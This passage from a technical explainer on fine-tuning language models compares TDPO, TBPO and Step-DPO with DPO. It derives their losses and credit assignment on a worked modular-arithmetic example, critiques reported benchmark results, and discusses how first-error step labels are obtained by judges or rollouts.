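But looking only one step ahead helps with credit assignment. In the modular arithmetic problem, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, $Q_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's chance of success. With the invented chances from the last section, writing "30" lowers it from 0.60 to 0.02, so the advantage of "30" is −0.58 for any $\beta$, and the text after it accounts for only −0.02. DPO's ideal scores at $\beta = 0.1$ were −0.34 for "30" and −0.61 for the later text. An ideally trained TDPO model would therefore attribute the failure to the first error more reliably, provided one adds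 the KL term to each token's log-ratio when reading its scores. However, real training data don't determine how credit is divided among tokens any more than they do in DPO, and Zeng and colleagues did not examine the scores of individual tokens.

### The two losses

Substituting the sums of advantages into the Bradley–Terry model gives the first version of the method, TDPO1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TDPO1}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(u - \delta)\big], \qquad \delta = \beta K(y_l) - \beta K(y_w)$$

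Here $u$ is DPO's margin. Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar (2025), in *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One*, show that this is DPO with a different reference: each answer's reference probability is multiplied by $e^{-K(y)}$. If $K$ is 4 on the chosen answer and 10 on the rejected one, their reference probabilities shrink by factors of about 55 and 22,000. Drift raises an answer's score because it lowers the reference probability. Drift on the rejected answer therefore increases the loss, so training discourages it, but drift on the chosen answer lowers the loss, so TDPO1 encourages it.

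Zeng and colleagues noticed this side effect. They expected it to speed up training but preferred stability, so their second version, TDPO2, removes it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TDPO2}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(u - \alpha\,\delta_2)\big], \qquad \delta_2 = \beta K(y_l) - \mathrm{sg}\big(\beta K(y_w)\big)$$

The symbol sg stands for stop-gradient, which means that training uses the value of $K(y_w)$ but treats it as a constant when updating the network. The constant $\alpha$ scales the whole term, and Zeng and colleagues set it to 0.5, with $\beta = 0.1$. Nothing in the derivation justifies the stop-gradient, so TDPO2 is better understood as a practical modification than as a consequence of the one-token objective.

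$K(y_w)$ still affects the size of the update. With a margin $u$ of 2 and the drifts of 4 and 10 above, $\delta$ is 0.6. The factor that multiplies every gradient term is then 0.119 for DPO, 0.154 for TDPO2 and 0.198 for TDPO1. Pairs whose rejected answer has drifted much further than the chosen one therefore receive larger updates.

### What happens to credit

For one pair, the gradient of the TDPO2 loss is

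$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\sigma(-u + \alpha\,\delta_2)\,\big[\nabla_\theta u - \alpha\beta\, \nabla_\theta K(y_l)\big]$$

The first term in the brackets is the same as in DPO, so all tokens still share one coefficient. The second term has the same weight at every position of the rejected answer. Its effect at each position depends on how far the policy's distribution has moved there, not on whether the token is wrong.

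At the start of training, the second term has no effect. The policy is a copy of the reference model, so the KL divergence is zero at every position. Zero is its minimum, so its gradient is also zero, and the first update is identical to DPO's. In the 120-token answer, the wrong number gets the same few per cent of the penalty as under DPO, and the correct tokens get the rest.

The methods separate once the policy has moved. Let $p_v$ be the current probability of token $v$ at some position and $p_v^{\text{ref}}$ its probability under the reference model. The derivative of the forward KL with respect to the token's logit is $p_v - p_v^{\text{ref}}$, so resisting drift pushes each logit by an amount proportional to $p_v^{\text{ref}} - p_v$. DPO lowers a rejected token's own logit in proportion to $1 - p$. Adding $\alpha$ times the push back gives, for TDPO2,

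$$1 - \big[(1 - \alpha)\,p + \alpha\,p^{\text{ref}}\big]$$

In place of the current probability there is a mixture of the current and original ones. For TDPO1, which corresponds to $\alpha = 1$, only the original probability remains. Suppose training has already lowered three tokens in rejected answers, leaving aside any cancellation with a chosen answer:

| Token | $p^{\text{ref}}$ | $p$ now | DPO | TDPO2, $\alpha = 0.5$ | TDPO1 |
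|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct "−2505" | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.055 | 0.01 |
| Wrong "30" | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| A confident mistake | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.275 | 0.05 |

The last three columns show the push on the token's logit before multiplication by the shared coefficient. Initially the push on "30" was 60 times the push on "−2505". The ratio has fallen to 9 under DPO, because the push on a correct token grows as its probability falls. It is about 14 under TDPO2 and still 60 under TDPO1. DPO's pushes strengthen as rejected tokens become less likely and weaken as chosen tokens become more likely, which may also explain why it drifts faster on rejected answers.

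So TDPO shifts credit a little towards tokens where the reference model's predictions were uncertain. This helps with a slip like "30", but the last row shows that a wrong number to which the reference model gave high probability gets the same protection as a correct one, and TDPO1 never strengthens the push against it.

TDPO also weakens the squeezing effect, in which penalising one token mainly raises the probability of the most likely alternative. TDPO2 raises the other logits in proportion to the same mixture instead of their current probabilities, which moves their shares back towards those in the reference model. But if "15" had only a small share in that model, the KL term does not favour it over other wrong numbers.

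When $\alpha$ is at most 1, the mixture is always below 1, so the KL term slows the fall in a rejected token's probability but never stops it. A larger $\alpha$ can stop it. With $\alpha = 5$, the push on "30" reverses once its probability drops to 0.25, so the KL term would keep the model from unlearning the mistake unless training on a chosen answer lowered the probability of "30" at the same position. This may explain why Zeng and colleagues, who tried values of 1, 1.5, 2 and 5, found the reward hard to improve at the higher ones.

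If a training run produces little drift, TDPO should end up close to DPO, and *TGDPO* (2025) reports very close scores for the two methods.

### The shared steps of the worked example

Lai and colleagues' correct and faulty solutions share steps 1 to 3, so those steps cancel out of the DPO loss. They also cancel under TDPO1, because each model's distribution at a shared position is the same for both solutions, which makes the two KL terms equal there.

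Under TDPO2, the KL terms at shared positions cancel in value, but their gradients don't, because the stop-gradient blocks only the gradient from the chosen answer's term. The rejected answer's term still pulls the distribution at every shared position back towards the reference model. If other pairs have lowered the probability of "−2505" from 0.99 to 0.90, this pair pushes its logit up by $0.5 \times 0.09 = 0.045$ times the shared coefficient. TDPO2 therefore gives correct opening steps some active protection against side effects of training, which DPO does not.

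The KL term protects the reference model's behaviour whether it was right or wrong. Suppose the reference model gave a correct token in step 2 a probability of 0.6, and training on other pairs has since raised it to 0.9. The KL term then pushes the token's logit down by 0.15 times the coefficient, which undoes part of the improvement. At the first token where the answers differ, the chosen and rejected tokens still receive DPO's full pushes up and down, and the KL term weakens both slightly once the model has begun to learn the difference.

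### Results from 2024

Zeng and colleagues first tested TDPO on the film-review task in which the drift had appeared. GPT-2 Large, already fine-tuned on IMDb reviews, continued the opening of a review, and a separate classifier scored how positive the result was. Every 100 training steps, they recorded the average score and the average sequential KL from the reference model. For a given amount of drift, both versions of TDPO scored higher than DPO, and TDPO2 scored highest. TDPO2 also kept the sequential KL of chosen and rejected answers closer together, while TDPO1 controlled the sequential KL less well, as expected from the analysis of its loss.

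Lower drift alone would be weak evidence, since TDPO2 directly penalises drift on rejected answers. The higher score at equal drift is more informative. But positive sentiment is a property of the whole text, so this experiment doesn't test whether the method handles local errors better.

The second experiment used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH), in which a person asks a question and annotators have chosen between two replies. The team fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on the chosen replies, then trained it with four methods. One was DPO with forward KL in place of reverse KL, from *Beyond Reverse KL*:

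| Method | Accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with forward KL | 54.71% | 4.708 |
| DPO | 59.43% | 3.196 |
| TDPO1 | 60.08% | 4.727 |
| TDPO2 | 67.33% | 4.915 |

Entropy here measures variety. The researchers sampled 25 replies to each prompt, excluding the least likely tokens at each position, and computed how widely the model spread its probability. Higher entropy means less predictable text, which may be more inventive or merely less coherent. They define accuracy as that of "generated responses relative to chosen completions", which leaves the calculation unclear. It is probably the share of test pairs in which the model's scores rank the chosen reply above the rejected one, as is usual in DPO training. If so, it does not measure how well the model writes replies.

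The gains in entropy and accuracy seem to have different sources. TDPO1 raised entropy by about half but barely changed accuracy, and nearly all of the accuracy gain came with TDPO2. TDPO2 differs from TDPO1 in both the stop-gradient and the halved KL term, and the dialogue experiment doesn't separate their effects.

The DPO baseline also looks low. With the same model and dataset, *Beyond Reverse KL* had reported an accuracy of 67.19% for ordinary DPO, almost the same as TDPO2's here. The two papers' results for the forward version are close, at 54.30% and 54.71%. All the accuracies in the earlier paper are multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test on 256 pairs and a standard error of about 3 points. The gap of nearly 8 points between the two DPO results is therefore unlikely to be chance alone. Training settings may explain it, and better settings for DPO might have removed most of TDPO2's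 lead in accuracy. The entropy values don't help explain the gap, because the two papers use very different scales.

Zeng and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare outputs. On the dialogue test prompts, models trained with DPO and both versions of TDPO won at least half of their comparisons with the replies annotators had chosen. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions in eight areas such as writing and mathematics, TDPO2 had a higher win rate than the other methods, including PPO. These results support a benefit in general chat quality, but none of the experiments measured whether the model made fewer reasoning errors.

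### TBPO: comparing tokens at the same position

In *TokenRatio*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) object that TDPO is less token-level than its name suggests. It still assumes a single Bradley–Terry comparison between whole answers and only changes how the result is spread over the tokens. The loss doesn't require the policy to make the preferred choice at each partial answer. This description is fair because TDPO adds up all the advantages before applying $\sigma$ once.

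Their alternative, TBPO (token-level Bregman preference optimisation), assumes a separate comparison at every position. It compares the first token of the chosen answer with the first token of the rejected one, then the second with the second, and so on. With $\rho_t(y)$ for the log-ratio of the token at position $t$, the margin at that position is

$$m_t = \beta\,\big(\rho_t(y_w) - \rho_t(y_l)\big) + c_t$$

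and $\sigma(m_t)$ is the assumed chance that the chosen answer's token wins. The correction $c_t$ is needed because the two tokens follow different texts, one of which may already be in a better position. TBPO takes its token scores from the same one-token objective as TDPO, and has two versions:

- TBPO-Q compares values of $Q_{\text{ref}}$, so $c_t$ is the difference between the two texts' $\beta \log Z(s)$. A small network attached to the language model estimates it.
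- TBPO-A compares advantages, so $c_t$ is the difference between their forward KL terms, multiplied by $\beta$. A formula estimates each term from a single token, and is unbiased only if that token came from the reference model.

If the two answers are equally long, the margins of TBPO-A add up to exactly TDPO1's $u - \delta$. The methods differ in what they do with the margins. TBPO computes a loss at each position and averages the results. With the settings Nguyen and colleagues used, their general formula reduces to

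$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TBPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{e^{-m_t} - m_t - 1}{4}\right]$$

where $T$ is the length of the shorter answer. Leaving aside any gradient through $c_t$, the coefficient on each of the two tokens at position $t$ is $\beta(1 + e^{-m_t})/4T$. Tokens no longer share one coefficient for the whole pair. At $m_t = 0$ the fraction $(1 + e^{-m_t})/4$ is 0.5, as in DPO. It rises to 0.66 at a position with a margin of −0.5 and falls to 0.40 at one with a margin of 0.5. Training thus concentrates on positions where the model's scores disagree with the label.

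The label, however, still covers only the whole answer, and the loss counts the chosen answer's token as the winner at every position. Nguyen and colleagues connect the two levels by multiplying the chances at all positions to get the chance that the whole answer wins. The products do not behave like probabilities of a preference. With two positions and even odds at each, the chosen answer wins with probability 0.25 and the rejected one with probability 0.25, which leaves half the cases unaccounted for. Rescaling the two products so that they add up to one gives

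$$\frac{\prod_t \sigma(m_t)}{\prod_t \sigma(m_t) + \prod_t \sigma(-m_t)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_t m_t\Big)$$

which is the whole-answer model that TBPO was meant to replace. Their theorem that TBPO recovers the best policy for the one-token objective assumes that the position-by-position preferences hold, as well as a sufficiently flexible network and data that cover every possible case. Nguyen and colleagues themselves call the method a surrogate derived from whole-answer preferences, and do not claim that better choices at single tokens are always enough.

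Tokens at the same position in the two answers may not correspond, either. In the modular arithmetic problem, the separately written correct answer reaches 3 in about 25 tokens. If it stops there, TBPO compares those tokens with the first 25 of the faulty answer and ignores the rest. The wrong "30" is at about position 96, so it never enters the loss, and TBPO penalises only correct text. DPO does include the error among the tokens whose probability it lowers.

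With Lai and colleagues' correct solution, steps 1 to 3 line up and cancel. In step 4, each word of the repeated-addition method is paired with whatever word of the division method is at the same position. The correction $c_t$ allows for one text being more promising than the other, but it cannot make unrelated words comparable. TBPO's assumptions fit best when the correct answer copies the faulty one up to the last equals sign. The texts before the two numbers are then identical, so no correction is needed, and choosing between "15" and "30" is a true choice between two next tokens.

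Despite these problems, TBPO did well in its authors' tests, and the correction seems to matter. Removing it lowered the average over six benchmarks from about 70.4 to 68.4 for a model based on Llama 3 8B. TBPO adds a moderate amount of training time. On the same four processors, DPO took 1 hour 52 minutes, TDPO 2 hours 29 minutes, TBPO-A 2 hours 38 minutes and TBPO-Q 2 hours 52 minutes. TDPO is slower than DPO partly because it computes a KL divergence over the full vocabulary at every position.

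Cutting answers off at the shorter length may help explain the good results, because it shifts training towards early tokens. Every pair includes a first token, but only pairs of long answers include a five-hundredth. Nguyen and colleagues attribute their gains in reasoning to better early decisions. In one of their examples, three quarters of the students in a grade have a desktop computer and 20 do not. The baseline model's first step, subtracting 20 from 75, leads it to a wrong answer, while the TBPO model starts by writing that a quarter of the students equals 20 and correctly gets 80. The error in the modular arithmetic answer comes much later, four fifths of the way through, after a sound plan and three correct steps, so a method that favours early tokens is less likely to reach it.

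## Step-DPO: comparing single steps at the first error

Lai and colleagues designed Step-DPO for solutions like the modular arithmetic one, in which the error comes late and the earlier steps are correct. The method finds the first wrong step, treats the correct steps before it as part of the prompt, and compares the wrong step with a correct alternative. Training raises the probability of the correct step and lowers that of the wrong one. Lai and colleagues compare this to a teacher who points out the line where a pupil went wrong instead of rejecting the whole solution.

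Step-DPO does not rely only on training the model to imitate correct solutions, because earlier work had found that imitation makes bad outputs more likely as well as good ones. Training therefore also needs a way to make the bad ones less likely.

### The loss

Let $x$ be the problem and $h$ the correct opening, which is every step before the first error. Let $d_w$ and $d_l$ be the correct and faulty versions of the disputed step. The loss is

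$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Step-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(d_w \mid x, h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(d_w \mid x, h)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(d_l \mid x, h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(d_l \mid x, h)}\right)\right]$$

In the modular arithmetic problem, $h$ is steps 1 to 3 plus the label "Step 4:". The faulty version $d_l$ adds 210 twelves and gets 30, and the correct version $d_w$ divides −2505 by 12 and gets 3.

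This is the DPO loss for two answers that both begin with $h$ and stop after the step being compared. A shared prefix cancels from DPO's margin, so moving $h$ into the prompt changes neither the loss nor its gradient.

The code that Lai and colleagues released confirms this. Their trainer inherits the standard DPO loss and changes only how text is tokenised, while a separate function attaches the opening steps to the prompt. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also trains its Step-DPO baseline with the standard DPO objective, on chains of reasoning that diverge at one step. One important change in Lai and colleagues' tokenisation is that it omits the end-of-text token that DPO trainers normally append to both answers, presumably because a model trained on it might learn to stop after a single step.

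So the novelty lies in the data. The two answers share a correct opening, and they end early. Ordinary DPO can use pairs with a shared opening too, so the cut is what separates the methods when the pairs are otherwise the same. With complete answers the margin would be

$$u_{\text{full}} = u_{\text{step}} + \beta\,(\text{log-ratio of the chosen remainder} - \text{log-ratio of the rejected remainder})$$

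Training can increase $u_{\text{full}}$ through the remainders alone, for example by making the closing line "The answer is: 6" less likely. As the margin grows, $\sigma(-u)$ falls, which weakens the gradient on step 4 along with the gradient on the rest of the text. Once the remainders are cut, the whole margin has to come from the disputed step.

### The policy this training aims at

*GPO* (2025) includes a theorem about training on such pairs. It assumes that the reference model writes both versions of the step and that preferences follow the reference model's advantage, $A_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy is then the one that solves an advantage-weighted imitation problem, and that policy reweights each possible step:

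$$\pi^*(d \mid x, h) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(d \mid x, h)\; e^{A_{\text{ref}}(d)/\beta}$$

TDPO's target policy has the same form, with a token in place of the step.

Step-DPO's labels satisfy the theorem's condition only loosely. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a slightly better step wins slightly more than half the time, and those mixed results determine how large the margin should become. In Step-DPO, the correct step is always labelled the winner. Suppose the model would reach the right answer 95% of the time after the division step and 2% of the time after the faulty one. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, the theorem's policy has a margin of 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93. But if the labels never vary, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows past 0.93. The factor $\sigma(-u)$ is still 0.28 at that point, so the learning rate and the number of passes through the data determine how far the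 policy moves.

### Collecting the pairs

The data come from mathematics problems with known answers. The model solves each problem from a prompt that ends "Let's think step by step. Step 1:", which leads it to number its steps. Lai and colleagues keep the solutions whose final answer is wrong.

Next, a person or GPT-4 checks the steps in order until the first error. The released code uses GPT-4o, which receives the problem, a correct solution and the wrong one. GPT-4o writes up to 200 words of analysis, labels each step "correct", "neutral" or "incorrect", and stops at the first incorrect step. The script that reads these labels treats the first step marked "neutral" or "incorrect" as the error, so a harmless step that only restates the problem could become the rejected one. If GPT-4o marks every step correct, the script discards the solution.

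The model then continues from the correct opening, 20 times per solution in the released code. Step-DPO keeps the continuations that reach the right final answer and uses the first step of each as a chosen step, so neither people nor GPT-4 have to write any mathematics. The scripts create a separate pair for every distinct chosen step, so one faulty step can appear in as many as 20 pairs. A wrong chosen step can still lead to the right answer if the model later corrects its error, so Lai and colleagues allow for a final check by people or GPT-4, which the released scripts omit.

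This sampling produces more pairs for mistakes that the model can already avoid. If each continuation has a 1% chance of reaching the right answer, all 20 fail 82% of the time and the problem yields no pair. With a 10% chance, all 20 fail 12% of the time. With a 60% chance, the problem yields 12 pairs on average, provided the correct steps are all worded differently. Step-DPO therefore mostly makes the model more reliable at steps it already gets right some of the time, and steps it never gets right produce no training pairs.

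The released dataset has 10,795 pairs. Lai and colleagues first gathered 374,000 correct step-by-step solutions and used 299,000 of them for supervised fine-tuning. The problems for Step-DPO came from the rest and from AQuA, a collection of algebra word problems.

### What the pair teaches about step 4

The earlier rough figures for the modular arithmetic answer suggest how much the cut helps. The first two rows of the table repeat the DPO estimates. The last two use the same assumptions, with 25 tokens in step 4 before the wrong number.

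| Pair | Rejected tokens left in the loss | Share of the push on "30" |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, correct answer written separately | 120 | 4.5% |
| DPO, same steps 1 to 3, then division | 50 | 9% |
| Step-DPO, division in step 4 | 26 | 15% |
| Step-DPO, same words in step 4 up to "= 15" | 1 | 100% |

Step-DPO leaves steps 5 and 6 out of the loss, so it does not penalise the valid inferences from 30 to 6. The loss still covers all of step 4, including its sound plan of adding twelves. The faulty version begins with "We" and the correct one with "Now", and that opening word accounts for 25% of the push, more than the wrong number does. Only a pair like the one in the last row isolates the error, and the pipeline produces such a pair only when the model happens to repeat its own wording and then gets the sum right.

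Drawing several corrections from the same point can partly make up for this. Suppose 12 of the 20 continuations succeed, eight by adding twelves correctly and four by division. Pairing each of them with the faulty step gives 12 pairs. The plan of adding twelves appears in all 12 rejected steps and in eight chosen ones, a difference of −4, while the slip appears in all 12 rejected steps and no chosen ones, a difference of −12. If every successful continuation used division, training would penalise the plan as much as the slip.

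Shorter texts also need a larger $\beta$. Lai and colleagues report using 0.5 for the 72B model and 0.4 for the others (the released scripts have 0.4 for the 72B models and 0.5 for a 7B one), compared with the 0.1 common in DPO. To reach a margin of 2, the summed log-ratios of the two steps must differ by 5 when $\beta = 0.4$, whereas those of two full answers must differ by 20 when $\beta = 0.1$. If all of that difference came from the rejected text, each of the 26 tokens in step 4 would lose about 0.19 in log-probability under Step-DPO, and each of the 120 tokens in the full answer would lose about 0.17 under DPO. The larger $\beta$ roughly offsets the shorter text, so it does not mean that Step-DPO keeps individual tokens closer to the reference model.

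### Assumptions about where errors sit

Step-DPO needs answers that divide into steps, each of which someone can judge given the earlier ones. Numbered labels mark the boundaries, but two steps with the same number can cover different amounts of work. The correct version of step 4 is nearly three times as long as the faulty one and finds the remainder of 3, which the faulty solution leaves to steps 5 and 6. The pair therefore also rewards doing more in one step. A chat reply with the wrong tone may have no useful step boundaries.

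Step-DPO also needs each failed solution to contain a first error. An arithmetic slip is a clear example, but a solution can fail without any single step being wrong. It may pursue correct but useless algebra until it reaches the length limit, or handle two of three cases correctly and never mention the third. A judge who must pick out one step in such a solution will make a partly arbitrary choice.

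Step-DPO treats every step before the marked error as correct. If the judge marks the error too early, training penalises a sound step in favour of another sound step, which adds noise but may do little harm. Marking it too late is worse, because the real mistake is then part of the prompt and both versions of the disputed step continue from it. The chosen version still reached the right answer, perhaps by contradicting the line above. Some of these pairs could teach the model to recover from mistakes, but others could teach it to write steps that do not follow from its own reasoning. The value of the data therefore depends heavily on how reliably GPT-4o or a person can find the first error.

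Finally, Step-DPO does not train on the text after the first error. This is reasonable in the modular arithmetic problem, where steps 5 and 6 would have been right if step 4 had been. But if a solution contains a second, unrelated error later on, the model is not trained to avoid it. Nor is the model trained to detect errors it has already made. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) instead optimises with rewards for all the steps.

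### Results on MATH

Lai and colleagues tested the method mainly on MATH, whose test set has 5,000 problems from algebra, geometry, number theory and other subjects at five levels of difficulty. They also used GSM8K, a test of 1,319 easier word problems. Training was short. With 128 pairs per update, four passes through the data come to roughly 340 updates for the larger models, and eight passes to roughly 670 for the 7B models. The table shows accuracy for models that had first gone through supervised fine-tuning on the 299,000 solutions:

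| Starting model | MATH before | MATH after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 52.9 | 54.1 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 54.8 | 55.8 | 88.2 | 88.5 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 54.9 | 56.9 | 90.0 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2 57B | 54.6 | 56.5 | 89.8 | 90.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 56.9 | 59.5 | 92.2 | 93.3 |
| Qwen2 72B | 61.7 | 64.7 | 92.9 | 93.9 |

All six models improved on MATH, by 1.0 to 3.0 points, and the larger ones gained more. Lai and colleagues suggest that larger models have more unused ability after supervised training. This is consistent with how the data are made, because pairs exist only for problems that a model sometimes solves.

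Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a general chat model, is an exception to this pattern. In the notes to their code, Lai and colleagues report that its score rose from 53.0 to 58.6, a bigger gain than any in the table. It had not gone through their supervised fine-tuning, so it may have had more left to learn about writing numbered solutions. That cannot be the whole explanation, because two other models that had skipped this fine-tuning gained much less. DeepSeekMath-RL, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning, went from 51.7 to 53.2, and Qwen2-72B-Instruct went from 69.4 to 70.8.

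The evidence is weaker on harder problems. The two 72B models gained 2.8 and 3.1 points on Odyssey-MATH, a set of competition-level problems. On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, one model went from 1 correct answer to 3 and the other from 5 to 4, which could easily be chance.

Lai and colleagues point out that Qwen2-72B-Instruct, which scored 70.8% after Step-DPO training, beat several commercial models of the time, including the November 2023 version of GPT-4, which scored 64.3%. This comparison is weak evidence for Step-DPO, because most of the gain over the model's published score of 59.7% came from a change of prompt. Their own prompt raised the score by 9.7 points to 69.4%, and Step-DPO training then added 1.4 points.

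Scores on MATH have since risen far above this range. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro led Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), a leaderboard that uses 500 of the problems, with 96.4%. GPT OSS 20B, a model with downloadable weights and less than a third as many parameters as the 72B models, scored 94.2%. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because performance has saturated, and it says some models may have seen the public problems in training. The 2024 results are still useful for comparing training methods on the same starting model. It is unclear whether the gains would carry over to current models, since a model that solves 96% of such problems leaves few first errors to collect.

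### The comparison with DPO

A gain over the starting model doesn't show that the step is a better unit than the whole answer. For that, Lai and colleagues trained two models with each method on 5,000 pairs:

| Starting model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 54.8 | 55.0 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2 72B | 61.7 | 62.5 | 64.1 |

Step-DPO led by 0.8 points at 7B and by 1.6 at 72B. How much of that is noise? If a model has a true accuracy of $p$ on problems of this kind, the standard error of its score on $n$ problems is

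$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{5000}} \approx 0.007$$

or 0.7 percentage points. For the difference between two independent scores it is about 1.0 point, which would make the lead at 7B unremarkable.

However, both methods were tested on the same problems from the same starting model, so their scores are not independent. The standard error of the difference depends on how often one model solves a problem that the other misses. If that happens on a fraction $f$ of the problems, the standard error is about $\sqrt{f/n}$, which is 0.45 points for $f = 0.1$ and 0.63 for $f = 0.2$. The lead at 7B is between 1.3 and 1.8 standard errors, and the lead at 72B between 2.5 and 3.6. So the 72B result is probably not due to chance in the choice of test problems, while the 7B result might be. These figures leave out the variation between training runs, and the comparison gives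 only one score for each setting.

The explanation for Step-DPO's lead over DPO depends on how DPO's training pairs were built. The released data include the full correct continuation after each chosen step, so one can build pairs of full answers that share the same opening. If DPO trained on pairs like that, the shared steps already cancelled in its loss, and Step-DPO's lead comes only from ending both answers after the first step where they differ. If the correct answers were independent solutions, the lead also includes the benefit of a shared opening, which DPO could have had without changing its loss.

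Lai and colleagues also tested DPO models on 3,000 held-out examples. They found that the models were poor at telling preferred from rejected outputs and that the reward margins soon levelled off, which they take as a sign that DPO cannot pinpoint errors. This agrees with other doubts about implicit rewards in mathematics. It is weaker evidence of better problem-solving, because models that rank outputs well are often not good at solving problems.

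Doubling the data from 5,000 pairs to about 10,000 made little difference. The 7B model stayed at 55.8, and the 72B model rose from 64.1 to 64.7.

### Who writes the correction

The source of the corrected steps mattered about as much as whether the method compared steps or whole answers. Step-DPO brought the 7B model to 55.8 with corrections from the model's own continuations and to 55.1 with corrections written by GPT-4. This difference of 0.7 is close to the 0.8 between DPO and Step-DPO, and just as uncertain. On these numbers, Step-DPO with GPT-4's corrections was no better than DPO on whole answers, which reached 55.0.

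Lai and colleagues attribute this to the low probability of GPT-4's text under the reference model, which they argue training struggles to raise because the gradient decays. But a low probability on its own makes a token's gradient larger, through the factor $1 - p$, so any decay would have to come from elsewhere, possibly from $\sigma(-u)$. If GPT-4 writes every chosen step and the model writes every rejected one, the policy can widen the margin just by learning to distinguish the two styles. The shared coefficient $\sigma(-u)$ then shrinks before the policy has learned much about arithmetic.

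Corrections generated by the model itself leave less of a shortcut to learn, because the same model wrote both versions of the step. They are also more likely to start with the same words as the faulty step, and the terms for those shared words cancel in the loss. This brings the pair closer to the ideal one, in which only the number differs.

Some of the "self-generated" training data may have come from a different model than the one being trained. The released training scripts for Qwen2-72B-Instruct and for the fine-tuned Qwen2 7B and 72B models all load the same dataset, and the scripts that create the data are set up for Qwen2-7B-Instruct. At least two of the three trained models therefore learned partly from another model's steps. If the published scores came from this shared dataset, then text from a related model is good enough for gains of up to 3 points, and GPT-4's corrections work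 less well more because they differ so much from the trained model's own text than because another model wrote them. This would also help explain why Qwen2-7B-Instruct gained the most, since the pairs would contain its own mistakes and corrections.

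## Labelling steps: finding the first error or scoring them all

Step-DPO depends on a judge who can find the first error. Lai and colleagues used a person or GPT-4, while other researchers estimate the quality of each step by sampling, or introduce errors at places they choose. Some also doubt that the first error is the right step to train on, so they use every step or look for the one that decides the outcome.

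### Reading until the first error

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how well readers can locate the first error in a solution. People with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics marked the first error in solutions written by twelve openly available models. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Three experts read each solution. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth and then a fifth, and kept the solution only if three of them gave the same verdict. The team discarded about 30% of solutions under this rule, even though the experts had a reference solution to compare with. The finished benchmark has 3,400 solutions.

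The table covers the solutions that contain an error. The last two columns, from *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, show how often two language models named exactly the right step.

| Problems | First three experts agreed | GPT-4o correct | o1-mini correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 70.0% | 88.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 54.4% | 83.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 45.8% | 80.2% |
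| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 45.2% | 74.8% |

GPT-4o, the judge in Step-DPO's released code, failed to identify the exact step of the first error in almost half of the faulty MATH solutions. It probably did better in Step-DPO, which gave it a correct solution for comparison and discarded solutions in which it found no error. A fair number of Step-DPO's pairs may still start from the wrong step. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, was much more accurate. Today's reasoning models are stronger than either, so a judge that reads each solution once is probably more reliable now than in 2024.

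First errors tend to come early. On GSM8K and MATH problems, faulty solutions average five to seven steps, and many first errors fall in the first four. On the olympiad-level problems, faulty solutions average almost nine steps, and many first errors fall between the second and the sixth. This affects what Step-DPO gains over DPO. If the first error is in step 2 of seven, treating the correct opening as part of the prompt protects only one step, and most of the difference comes from leaving out the five steps after the error. The distribution may differ for other models, since some of the models that generated these solutions were small and weak.

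*Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) builds its test by having a language model insert a specified type of error into a correct solution, so the researchers already know where the error is. But inserted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones a model makes by itself.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also uses ProcessBench to test process reward models, and treats the first step that scores below 0.5 as the error. The paper's own method improved on a comparable model by 9.2%, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had far more step-level training data, was still the strongest overall. A model trained on pseudo-labels, which a machine assigns instead of annotators, performed very badly. Machines also produced the labels for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, so automatic labelling can work, but the results depend heavily on the procedure.

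### Estimating a step's prospects with rollouts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer. A language model continues the solution $N$ times from the end of the step, and a program compares each final answer $a_j$ with the known answer $a^*$. The share that match is the soft label:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

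The hard label is 1 if any rollout succeeds and 0 if all fail. Math-Shepherd used eight rollouts per step on about 440,000 solutions. At six steps per solution, that is about 21 million completions, which the paper describes as expensive but much cheaper than human annotation.

In the modular arithmetic problem, suppose again that the model reaches the right answer 60% of the time after step 3 and 2% of the time after the faulty step 4. If five of eight rollouts from step 3 succeed, the soft label is 0.625. Its standard error is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 8} = 0.17$, and halving that would take 32 rollouts. The hard label is more reliable for step 3, because all eight rollouts would fail only 0.07% of the time. But there is a 15% chance ($1 - 0.98^8$) that at least one of eight rollouts from step 4 succeeds, which would label the faulty step correct. The first step marked wrong would then most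 likely be step 5, so a Step-DPO pair built from these labels would include the error in its prompt.

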